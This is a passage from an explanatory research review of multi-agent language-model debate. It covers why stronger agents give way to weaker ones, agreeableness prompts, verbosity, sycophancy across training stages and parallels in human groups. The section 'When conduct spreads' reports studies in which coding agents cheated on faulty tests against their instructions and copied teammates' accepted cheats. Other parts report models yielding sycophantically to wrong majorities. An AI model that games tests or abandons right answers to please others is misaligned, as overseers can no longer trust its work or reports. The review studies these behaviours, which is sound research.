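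### What the group gains when the stronger agent leads

On average, Xu and colleagues' groups scored higher than their stronger agent did alone (62.3%), whether that agent spoke first (68.8%) or last (66.4%).

The two speaking orders differed much less in accuracy than in influence. About 45% of questions counted towards the influence measure, so a shift of 21 points means the stronger agent's answer replaced the weaker pair's on roughly 9 questions in every 100. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points because, in some of these cases, either both answers were wrong or the weaker pair's answer was right, which cancelled out some of the gain.

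The two stronger models also had quite different results. The table averages Xu and colleagues' results over the five weaker partners and the four collections. It includes a version in which a prompt made the stronger agent less agreeable.

| Stronger agent | How it took part | Disagreements it won | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (52.6% alone) | Spoke last | 48% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Spoke last, less agreeable | 57% | 61.9% |
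| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Spoke first | 73% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (72.0% alone) | Spoke last | 69% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spoke last, less agreeable | 80% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spoke first | 87% | 74.1% |

The groups with Gemini 2.5 Flash outscored that model by 9 to 11 points. The groups with Gemini 3 Flash outscored it by 2 points when it spoke first, but scored slightly below it when it spoke last, by 1.5 to 3.4 points with three of its five partners. So who speaks first can alone determine whether a group matches its best member, at least when that member is much stronger than the others.

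The comparison with the stronger agent alone probably makes debate look better than it is. The lone agent replied once, in a format that put its answer before a very brief justification, so it may have had little chance to work through the question in writing. In a debate, the same agent answered four times and could read several justifications before its final answer. Xu and colleagues didn't test a lone agent that reconsidered its answer three times. Some of the groups' gain may therefore come from the extra writing rather than from the weaker agents' ideas.

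### Being less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then looked for a way to help a stronger agent that speaks last. They wrote prompts based on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness. The high-agreeableness prompt instructed an agent to accommodate the others' reasoning and favour compromise when disagreements persist. The low-agreeableness prompt instructed it to challenge flaws in their reasoning and keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence. These instructions directly affect an agent's stubbornness, as defined in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

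The table shows the change from the same debates without a personality prompt, in percentage points.

| Agents given the prompt | Prompt | Stronger agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | More agreeable | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Stronger agent | Less agreeable | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Weaker pair | More agreeable | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Weaker pair | Less agreeable | −4.8 | −2.4 |

Influence always moved towards the less agreeable side. The prompts hardly changed how accurate the models were when working alone, so their effect came from how the agents responded to one another. A less agreeable stronger agent recovered almost half the influence it had lost by speaking last. In the machine key example, the stronger agent keeps the diameter of the shaft as its answer and objects to the others' reasoning. Both copies of Flash-Lite switch to the right answer in the next round.

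Making the stronger agent more agreeable did the most harm. Many developers train models to be accommodating, so this result may matter more in practice than the modest gain from low agreeableness. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) treats excessive agreement in debate as a form of sycophancy, in which an agent puts harmony before its task.

More influence for the stronger agent didn't always make the group more accurate. When the weaker pair was more agreeable, the stronger agent gained 3.8 points of influence and accuracy stayed the same. Xu and colleagues also made the stronger agent less agreeable and the weaker pair more agreeable at the same time. Compared with changing only the stronger agent, this raised the share of disagreements it won from 68.4% to 71.4% but lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. They conclude that the weaker agents had useful contributions that too much deference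 suppressed, though a difference of 0.9 points is weak evidence.

Being less agreeable does little to help an agent's group unless the agent is much more likely than its partners to be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was on average 11 points more accurate than its partners, gained 9 points of influence by being less agreeable, but its groups gained only 0.3 points of accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash, which was 31 points more accurate than its partners, gained 10 points of influence, and its groups gained 3 points of accuracy.

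The effect also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, Xu and colleagues tried a shorter prompt that named the trait but didn't say how to handle disagreement. With this prompt, the stronger agent's influence was only 4 points higher when its agreeableness was low than when it was high, compared with 17 points for the same models under the detailed prompts. Most of the effect for this pairing therefore seems to come from explicit instructions to yield or hold firm. Making the stronger agent less agreeable with the shorter prompt didn't improve accuracy either, as the group scored 74.2%, against 74.4% with no personality prompt.

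### Longer arguments

Another set of prompts told agents either to present their reasoning confidently and assertively (high extraversion) or to be reserved and cautious (low extraversion). More extraverted agents generally wrote longer justifications, but they didn't gain influence. A side that received either prompt lost 3 to 4 points of influence. However, all the agents had instructions to explain themselves very briefly, so even the longer justifications were probably short.

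Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested much longer arguments and found that they could do harm. In their experiments, one agent reads messages from five peers, in random order, and makes the final decision in a single answer without explanation. Some peers have instructions to defend a particular wrong answer, while the rest answer honestly. The experimenters varied the number of misleading peers, their ability, and the length and style of their arguments.

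The number of misleading peers had the largest effect. Some questions in BBQ, the test for social bias, don't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". On questions of this kind about gender, GPT-4o was right 96% of the time with two misleading peers, 83% with three and 17% with five. Reasoning before answering didn't prevent the drop. On similar questions about race, the reasoning model o4-mini's accuracy fell from 99% with two misleading peers to 67% with three and 28% with five.

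Misleading peers did less damage when they were less capable. Qwen2.5-14B scored about 47% on MMLU-Pro with five honest peers. Its score fell to 31% when three of the peers were misleading copies of itself, but only to 37% when the three were misleading copies of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% with three misleading copies of itself and 23% with three misleading copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The deciding agent didn't know which models had written the messages, so the difference had to come from the text, although Ko and colleagues call it an effect of perceived expertise. These results are evidence against the idea that weaker agents are especially persuasive, but three of them together could still mislead a stronger one.

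Ko and colleagues tested length by asking one misleading peer for arguments ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs. The idea came from research linking people's speaking time to leadership. All the agents in a test ran on the same model. With Qwen2.5-14B, the average argument grew from roughly 45 words to more than 250 on most tasks. The table shows how accurate the deciding agent was with the shortest and longest arguments.

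| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B: one sentence | Qwen2.5-7B: three paragraphs | Qwen2.5-14B: one sentence | Qwen2.5-14B: three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ gender, enough information | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| BBQ race, enough information | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| BBQ gender, too little information | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| BBQ race, too little information | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
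| MMLU-Pro | 38.8% | 36.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Choosing the right software tool | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The long arguments lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by about 10 points on BBQ questions that contained enough information to answer, but by less than 1 point on MMLU-Pro. This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Xu and colleagues, who used MMLU-Pro and other exam-style questions but not BBQ. Both studies suggest that length matters little on exam questions.

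Even the 10-point drop may have causes other than length. The misleading agent wrote a new argument for each length, so the longer ones could also include more reasons. The honest peers also kept to one sentence by default, which made the misleading message stand out.

Style can matter even when length hardly changes. Ko and colleagues told three misleading peers to stress their credentials, their logic or the reader's emotions, which changed the length of their messages by only about 5 words. These styles misled Qwen2.5-7B no more than neutral arguments did. Qwen2.5-14B lost further accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the peers stressed credentials or logic. All three styles lowered its accuracy on BBQ questions that gave too little information to answer, by up to 7 points.

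### The same content in more words

A fair test of verbosity has to make a message longer without adding reasons. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, using MMLU questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. Hunyuan-7B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it replies, argued for a wrong option. The experimenters included its reasoning in the message, left it out, or replaced it with padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion. The reasoning averaged 362 tokens, and each replacement was as long as the reasoning it replaced.

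| Text added to the argument | Share of right answers that changed to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding had about four fifths of the effect of real reasoning. Qwen adopted the wrong option 47.0% of the time with 20 tokens of padding, hardly more than with none, and 67.8% of the time with 1,000 tokens. Restating the conclusion once among the padding raised the rate to about 73%, and repeating it ten times had no further effect.

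Content still mattered, because adding another model's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than giving no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added reasoning was flawed or contradicted the argument.

This is good evidence that length alone can change an answer, but it covers only one pair of small models, and Qwen had to answer immediately with a single letter. The padding may also have distracted Qwen instead of persuading it. Hundreds of meaningless tokens could make it harder for a small model to use the question, so the option named in the argument would be the easiest to choose. In the wider experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models that reasoned before answering gave in less often, by about 3 points when the argument came without the persuader's reasoning and 10 points when it came with it.

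In the same experiment, weaker models were easier to persuade, while the persuading model's ability made less difference. This agrees with Nikeghbal and colleagues' finding that flip rates depend mostly on which model is challenged. It also suggests that the advantage Ko and colleagues found for more capable peers may not be very general.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested a much smaller increase in length and found that it had little effect. Eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters rated how likely various claims were to be true, then read another participant's estimate and revised their own. The message gave the same estimate in 7 or 21 words, and other versions added that the participant was certain or only guessing. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds.

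Lengthening the message from 7 to 21 words changed a population's final average belief by about 5 percentage points, averaged over the eight models, whereas expressing certainty changed it by 19 points and expressing doubt by 15. Small effects add up over 30 rounds, so all of these changes would be smaller after a single exchange. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, 20 tokens of padding had almost no effect, but 20 random tokens raised the share of answers that changed to the wrong option from 46.3% to 54.7%.

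The effect of filler probably differs between models, since the empty remarks that Hao and colleagues tested helped sway GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Longer messages can also help a reader tell right from wrong. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) limited answers to between 30 and 300 words before a judge chose between a true one and a false one. Most of the models made the fewest confident mistakes at 90 to 120 words, and only some made more beyond that length. The study didn't hold content fixed, but it shows why longer arguments need not always favour the wrong side.

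So a large amount of extra text can sway a small model that answers immediately, even when the text adds no information. None of these experiments repeats this test with a large model that reasons before answering, or with a wordy weaker agent and a stronger one. Verbosity would help weaker agents steer a group only if they wrote more than stronger ones, and Ko and colleagues' word counts suggest they don't. Given the same length instructions, Qwen2.5-7B wrote shorter arguments than Qwen2.5-14B in nearly every case.

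## Why do stronger agents give way?

Teams of language models tend to settle disagreements by compromise, even when every member can identify the best-informed one. A unanimous group can also lead an agent to answer a question wrongly that it answers correctly alone. Many researchers suspect that models do this because developers train them to be agreeable, but tests have only partly supported that explanation.

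### Knowing the expert and using the expert

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents three exercises that psychologists use to study human groups. In two, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. The team's error is the total number of places its items are from their positions in an official ranking, so an item that belongs first but is ranked third adds 2. A random ranking would have an error of about 75 on average. In the third exercise, the team ranks four candidates for student president, and the facts that all members share point to the wrong order. A random ranking would have an error of 5 on average.

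The agents were all Claude 3.5 Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. The experimenters made one agent the expert by giving it the official reasoning or the hidden facts about the candidates. The agents then held four rounds of discussion, speaking in random order, and voted. In some runs, the experimenters told everyone who the expert was. They also instructed the agents to start from the expert's ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging.

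| Average error | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion itself added little error. The loss came from grouping an expert with three agents that knew less.

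Pappu and colleagues divide this loss into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it learns who the expert is, and the leveraging gap is how far the team still falls short of the expert. In the two survival exercises, nearly all of the loss was the leveraging gap. The teams knew whom to trust and still didn't use that agent's ranking. In the student election, however, naming the expert removed over 40% of the loss. When the experimenters divided the hidden facts among all four agents, telling the team who knew what reduced its excess error, relative to a single agent with all the facts, from 66% to 17%. With a standard error of 18 points, the remaining 17% could be due to chance.

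Better instructions also helped. A prompt found by automatic search reduced the error on the Moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. It told the agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert exactly. Pappu and colleagues conclude that discussion is the obstacle, since the prompt worked by suppressing it. But the prompt closed about two thirds of the gap between the group and the expert, so these models could defer to an expert when told forcefully enough.

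### Meeting in the middle

The transcripts suggest that agents seek a compromise even when they accept the expert's reasons. In one Moon discussion, the expert refuses to move a portable heater up the list because the crew is on the sunlit side and the spacesuits control temperature. Another agent calls these points valid but still proposes eighth place as a compromise.

To see how common this was, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such behaviour in about 30 conversations per exercise, all with a named expert. Two people checked 50 of these conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. The table shows how the frequency of each behaviour correlated with the team's shortfall from the expert. A positive number means teams fell further short of the expert when the behaviour was more common.

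| Behaviour | Moon | Yacht | Student president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert accommodates the others | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

None of the yacht correlations is statistically significant, nor is the −0.27 for the Moon. The others fit the idea that compromise wastes expertise, but part of the link is automatic, because any compromise moves the ranking away from the expert's. The conversations also came from three different combinations of models, so a model that both compromised more and ranked items worse could produce the same correlations.

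The last row is the most direct evidence of stronger agents giving way, since it shows experts abandoning parts of a better ranking. But the team could do badly even if an expert kept its ranking, because the expert had only one of the four votes.

Pappu and colleagues also compared teams of two, four and eight agents, each with a single expert. The shortfall grew with team size in all three exercises, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59. The researchers suggest that agents in larger teams face more pressure to compromise. But simple averaging would also make the shortfall grow. Suppose an item belongs in 13th place, the expert puts it there, and every other agent puts it 5th. The average position is 9th in a team of two, 7th in a team of four and 6th in a team of eight, so the error rises from 4 to 6 to 7 even without extra pressure to compromise.

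Averaging may also protect a team against sabotage. When the experimenters gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results hardly suffered. The test had only three runs per condition, but averaging is a plausible explanation because it gives little weight to any single ranking, whether very good or very bad.

### How large is the loss on ordinary questions?

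In the study's best-known result, teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal selector on five sets of benchmark questions. The selector gets a question right whenever at least one of the four agents answered it correctly alone, so the gaps don't measure how far teams fell short of their best member. This standard also rewards lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 68% of the time.

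The table compares the teams with both standards, using 100 questions from each set. SimpleQA has short factual questions, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions written by specialists, and MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems.

| Accuracy | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
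| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Without a named expert, the teams finished within 2 points of their best member on four of the five sets, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 questions. On the fifth, MATH-500, the team scored 10.5 points below its best member. Its members scored 73.5%, 59.5%, 37.5% and 33.5% alone, and a vote without discussion gave 61%. The voting rule therefore accounts for the loss, which discussion slightly reduced.

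On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% and its three partners scored between 12.5% and 15%. A vote among the four scored only 14%, but the team reached 28% after discussion. The weaker agents had probably adopted many of GPT-5's right answers, which would mean that the stronger agent steered the weaker ones in this case.

Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four sets and came within half a point on the fifth. The comparison favors the teams, because the experimenters named an expert for each question and chose an agent with the right answer whenever there was one, which is information no single model has. But the teams still scored 2.3 to 11.5 points below the last column, which they could have matched by copying the named agent every time. So the benchmarks do show teams failing to use expertise, though much less than the 41.1% suggests. The large losses come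 from the ranking exercises, which used small models from 2024 and let agents compromise between their answers, as a multiple-choice question does not.

Better organisation can turn the loss into a gain. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) let teams learn how to run their discussions. One member reviewed transcripts of earlier attempts and proposed new roles and stages, and the experimenters kept the strategies that worked on practice problems. On each new problem, the team ran up to ten strategies, and one member chose among the resulting solutions.

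A team of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 66.7% on five sets of mathematics and physics problems. Its best member scored 48.8% alone, and o3-mini scored 58.7% when it played every role with about the same amount of computation. On 59.0% of the problems, at least one member was right when working alone, so the team solved some problems that no member had solved alone. In one case, checking each step led the team to reject the majority's wrong answer and keep the only right one. A second team gained much less on knowledge and logic questions, scoring 72.8% compared with 72.1% for one model playing every role. Across all eight sets, teams improved most where outside models could best tell right reasoning from wrong (a rank correlation of 0.90).

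### Breaking with a wrong majority

A wrong majority is hard to overturn even in logic puzzles, where agents can check the answers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. Teams, usually of three agents, proposed a role for every character and then debated the characters one at a time.

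Agents that began a round in a wrong majority rarely finished it with the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. Because these agents started out wrong, the figures measure how readily they gave up a shared mistake, not how well a stronger agent defends a right answer against weaker ones. The figures do show that defending a right answer may not be enough, because two weak agents that share a mistake and almost never abandon it will win the vote.

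The models had different teammates, which affected their rates. Wu and colleagues also didn't test how often each model corrects itself without a debate, so some of the stronger models' advantage may come from reworking the puzzle.

Debate still improved accuracy on balance, raising the agents' average from 35% to 77% on puzzles with four characters and from 23% to 45% on those with eight. Having a strong agent in the minority predicted less agreement but not significantly lower final accuracy.

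An outnumbered agent can be much less likely to give way if it has a single ally. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B humanities questions that it could answer correctly alone, along with arguments from four other models. When all four argued for the same wrong answer, Llama gave that answer 80% of the time. When one of the four argued for the right answer instead, the rate fell to 13%. In a related test with three peers, an ally that stated the right answer without arguing for it provided 80% to 90% of the benefit of one that argued for it.

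The protection was weaker when the program presented the peers' messages as Llama's own earlier replies. Three wrong peers out of four were then enough to mislead it 60% of the time. So the way a debate program inserts messages into a prompt can affect whether a stronger agent gives way.

### Does training for agreeableness cause yielding?

One hypothesis is that stronger agents give way because they learned to agree with users during training and carry the habit into discussions with other agents. Developers usually train language models on people's preferences between replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

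Pappu and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback is a cause of the compromises in their expert teams, but they say they haven't shown it. *The Cost of Consensus* states more firmly that such yielding comes largely from human feedback, though it also finds that peers' messages can harm reasoning in ways that have little to do with agreeableness. Xu and colleagues showed that prompts for agreeableness make agents yield more, but this doesn't explain the models' usual behaviour.

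If the hypothesis is right, base models should yield less than the finished models made from them. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the two in four model families under three kinds of peer pressure, using questions that both versions answered correctly without pressure. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model gave in at least as often as the finished one. When the peers' arguments appeared as the model's own earlier replies, the Qwen base model gave in 92% of the time and the finished model 38%, so later training evidently made that model more resistant.

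In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that why models give way depends on when the pressure comes. They tested 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Every base model moved towards the named option and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. This kind of deference must come from the pretraining text, since base models have had no other training.

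In the other test, the model answered and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their right answers. Finished models gave up more than half of the right answers they had held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user named a different answer instead, finished models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence had changed only 12% to 52% of answers when it came before the question.

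These results are compatible with those of Kumarappan and Mujoo, whose models read their peers' arguments before giving any answer. In most debates, an agent answers first and then meets disagreement, which is closer to the situation where later training did increase yielding. So the hypothesis may be partly right for debate. But human preferences can't be the whole explanation. In the Tülu 3 family, yielding peaked after training on example conversations, and training on preferences reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it rose at every stage.

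Neither study tested compromise between a stronger and a weaker agent. Both used small models that had to answer immediately with a single letter, and in Yao and colleagues' study the pressure came from a user rather than a peer.

Researchers could run a better test by saving one model after each stage of training and giving every version the same transcript, in which an expert and several less informed agents disagree about a ranking. Each version would receive the expert's information, see the expert's initial ranking as its own, and then write a final ranking. Using a fixed transcript would help because the base model may be bad at holding a conversation. The researchers would also need to measure how accurate each version is alone, how firmly it holds its ranking, and how much it changes that ranking when nobody disagrees. If training on preferences causes the compromises, the final rankings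 should move further towards the middle of the agents' rankings after that stage. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on identical conversations, rewarding compromise in one and penalising it in the other, and then place each in mixed teams.

### Training agents to resist and to accept

Training can make a stronger agent less likely to give way, whatever the original cause. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions. The models answered independently, then took turns until they agreed or had taken four turns. The team was 8.7 points less accurate when the stronger model went first than when it went second. That gap was 82% of the difference in accuracy between the two models working alone.

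This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that speaking first helps, because in both experiments the agent that was the first to have to respond to another's answer lost influence. In Xu and colleagues' debates, a late speaker read the others' answers before giving its own. In the trivia debates, both models had already answered, so the one that went first was also the first to see a rival answer and reconsider. If it gave way, the two agreed and the discussion ended.

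To make the stronger model more selective, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues generated branching conversations in which two small models tried to persuade each other. Every reply received a score:

score = 1 if the reply gives a right answer (otherwise 0) + the scores of all direct replies to it.

A correct reply followed by two correct replies, with nothing after them, therefore scores 3. A wrong reply can also score well if it leads the conversation to the correct answer. The experimenters compared alternative replies at the same point in a conversation and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. They balanced the training examples between resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones.

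The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model on new conversations. Half of them tested whether the model kept a right answer, and half tested whether it accepted a correction.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| To accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| To resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
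| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist made two smaller models better at keeping right answers, but not the large one. In other tests, some of the large model's training runs left it refusing to answer questions at all. Balanced training improved both abilities and raised the mixed team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. With balanced training, the loss caused by an unfavourable speaking order also fell from 82% to 18% of the difference between the models.

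After balanced training, a smaller model's decisions to switch or stay could be predicted about 96% of the time from only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Choosing this way works well when the right answer seems more likely to the model once it has seen both. A stronger agent trained this way could still give way to a weaker one whose mistake seems plausible.

Later researchers have tried other methods, such as training agents to use one another's confidence ratings, as in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. Training against excessive agreement can also make a model give way sooner. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) includes a conversation about banning gutka, a form of chewing tobacco, in which the original model keeps its assigned position through five turns and the trained model drops it at the first objection. One conversation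 is weak evidence of the average effect, but it is a reason to test trained agents in long discussions as well as short ones.

### When conduct spreads

Agents can also copy one another's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault.

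Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying, but after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

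Stronger agents may have given way partly because the record showed them a method that worked, which is different from social pressure. The label clearly mattered as well, since adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Dissent also helped, as it did in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments. When the record included one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after a warning from one honest agent and to 2 after warnings from two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

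Susceptibility varied widely between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid doesn't relate these differences to how well each model solves the problems. None of the experiments put live agents of unequal ability in the same team, so they can't show whether weaker agents lead stronger ones into cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that some stronger models copied cheating from small ones, while others hardly ever did.

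## Does the same happen in small human groups?

People also give less able partners too much say, and confident, dominant or talkative people gain influence that their ability doesn't explain. AI groups show similar patterns, though often for different reasons. Human teams are said to use a known expert better than AI groups do, but that depends on whether the expert can show that an answer is right.

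### When a weaker partner makes a pair worse

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to spot a faint target. Two displays of six striped patches flashed one after the other, and in one display a single patch had slightly higher contrast. Each person decided alone which display contained the target. If the two disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer.

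The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is how quickly their choices improve as the target gets easier to see. Someone with a sensitivity of 1.0 does as well on a given target as someone with 0.5 does on a target that stands out twice as much. The researchers measured each pair's sensitivity in the same way, using its joint answers.

The model that fitted best assumes that partners share only their confidence. Suppose the true contrast difference is *c*, positive if the target is in the second display and negative if it is in the first. Each person sees *c* plus random noise, and the lower the noise, the higher the person's sensitivity, *s*. Confidence is what the person sees divided by their usual noise. It therefore averages *s* × *c*, and its own noise is 1 for everybody. The partners add their confidences and choose the second display if the total is positive. The total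 averages (*s*₁ + *s*₂) × *c*. Its noise is √2, because independent noises combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing one by the other gives

pair sensitivity = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

A weaker partner adds as much noise to the total as a stronger one but less information about the target. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the stronger partner's. The table pairs a stronger partner with a sensitivity of 1.0 with each of two weaker ones. The percentages are for a target that the stronger partner alone would place correctly 84% of the time.

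| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Pair's sensitivity | Weaker partner alone | Stronger partner alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.13 | 73% | 84% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 62% | 84% | 82% |

Even with a partner who is not much better than chance, the pair loses only about 2 points here. They could avoid this loss if they could tell each other what they saw and, separately, how reliable their eyesight was. The best possible pair sensitivity would then be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is 1.17 in the first case and 1.04 in the second, and never falls below the better member's. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* attributes the loss to people communicating the two things as a single ratio, which the listener can't separate.

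In the first experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, 15 pairs of people with similar ability outperformed their better members. In the next, the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display on some trials. The advantage disappeared, and in most cases where the weaker partner had less than 0.4 of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair did worse than its better member. A line fitted to the results gives a break-even point of about 0.43, very close to the prediction, although only 11 pairs took part.

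The noise changed from trial to trial, so nobody could have learned whom to trust. But *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that pairs still lost their advantage when the noise always affected the same person. It also reports that working with a much weaker partner no longer did any harm when partners showed their confidence on a non-verbal scale supplied by the experimenters instead of talking. But partners of similar ability gained less from the scale than from free conversation.

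*Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, a later study with teenagers, supports the formula fairly well. The weaker partner had on average 0.70 of the stronger one's sensitivity among younger adolescents and 0.76 among older ones. The formula predicts that the younger pairs should reach 1.20 times their better member's sensitivity and the older pairs 1.24 times, and they reached 1.13 and 1.25.

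### Following the more confident person

Pairs may not need to talk to gain from sharing confidence. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested 38 people separately on the same kind of task and matched them into 19 pairs by accuracy. Taking the more confident partner's answer on each trial beat the better partner in 18 of the 19 pairs.

Koriat then showed people pictures and asked which line was longer or which shape was larger. On some questions, most people chose the wrong answer. The table shows how often each rule gave the right answer.

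| Task | Better partner | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint target | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines and shapes most people judge correctly | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes most people misjudge | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

People seem to be more confident in the answer most others would give, whether or not it is true. The more confident person is more likely to be right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but more likely to be wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, because most people would choose Sydney.

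In these tests, Koriat matched partners of similar accuracy and rescaled everyone's confidence to the same average and spread, so nobody could win by being habitually overconfident. Real conversations have neither adjustment, so Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had 40 real pairs compare lines and another 40 answer true-or-false geography questions. When partners disagreed, the answer with the higher initial confidence won 58% of the time for lines and 65% for geography. Higher confidence therefore helped an answer win, but much less than the rule of always following the more confident partner assumes.

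Talking made pairs more accurate on items that most people get right and less accurate on the others, with no clear effect on accuracy overall. It also made people more confident in their mistakes. On the lines that most people misjudge, the average confidence of partners who settled on a wrong answer rose from 72% before talking to 80% afterwards.

There is evidence that good arguments can beat confidence. Koriat describes reasoning experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which groups tended to adopt the right answer if any member had it, even when the members who were wrong were more confident. Partners judging line lengths or relying on half-remembered maps have few arguments to offer, which is probably why talking didn't correct their errors. Discussion may also carry information that a confidence rating leaves out. *Does interaction matter?* tested whether the confidence rule could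 replace conversation, and by Koriat's account, the groups that talked were more accurate than the rule predicts.

### Treating unequal partners as equals

Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes the clearest human parallel to a weaker agent's influence, an experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015). They put 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China into pairs for 256 rounds of a target-spotting task. A screen separated the partners, who each gave an answer and a confidence rating. When they disagreed, the experimenters picked one of them at random to make the final decision.

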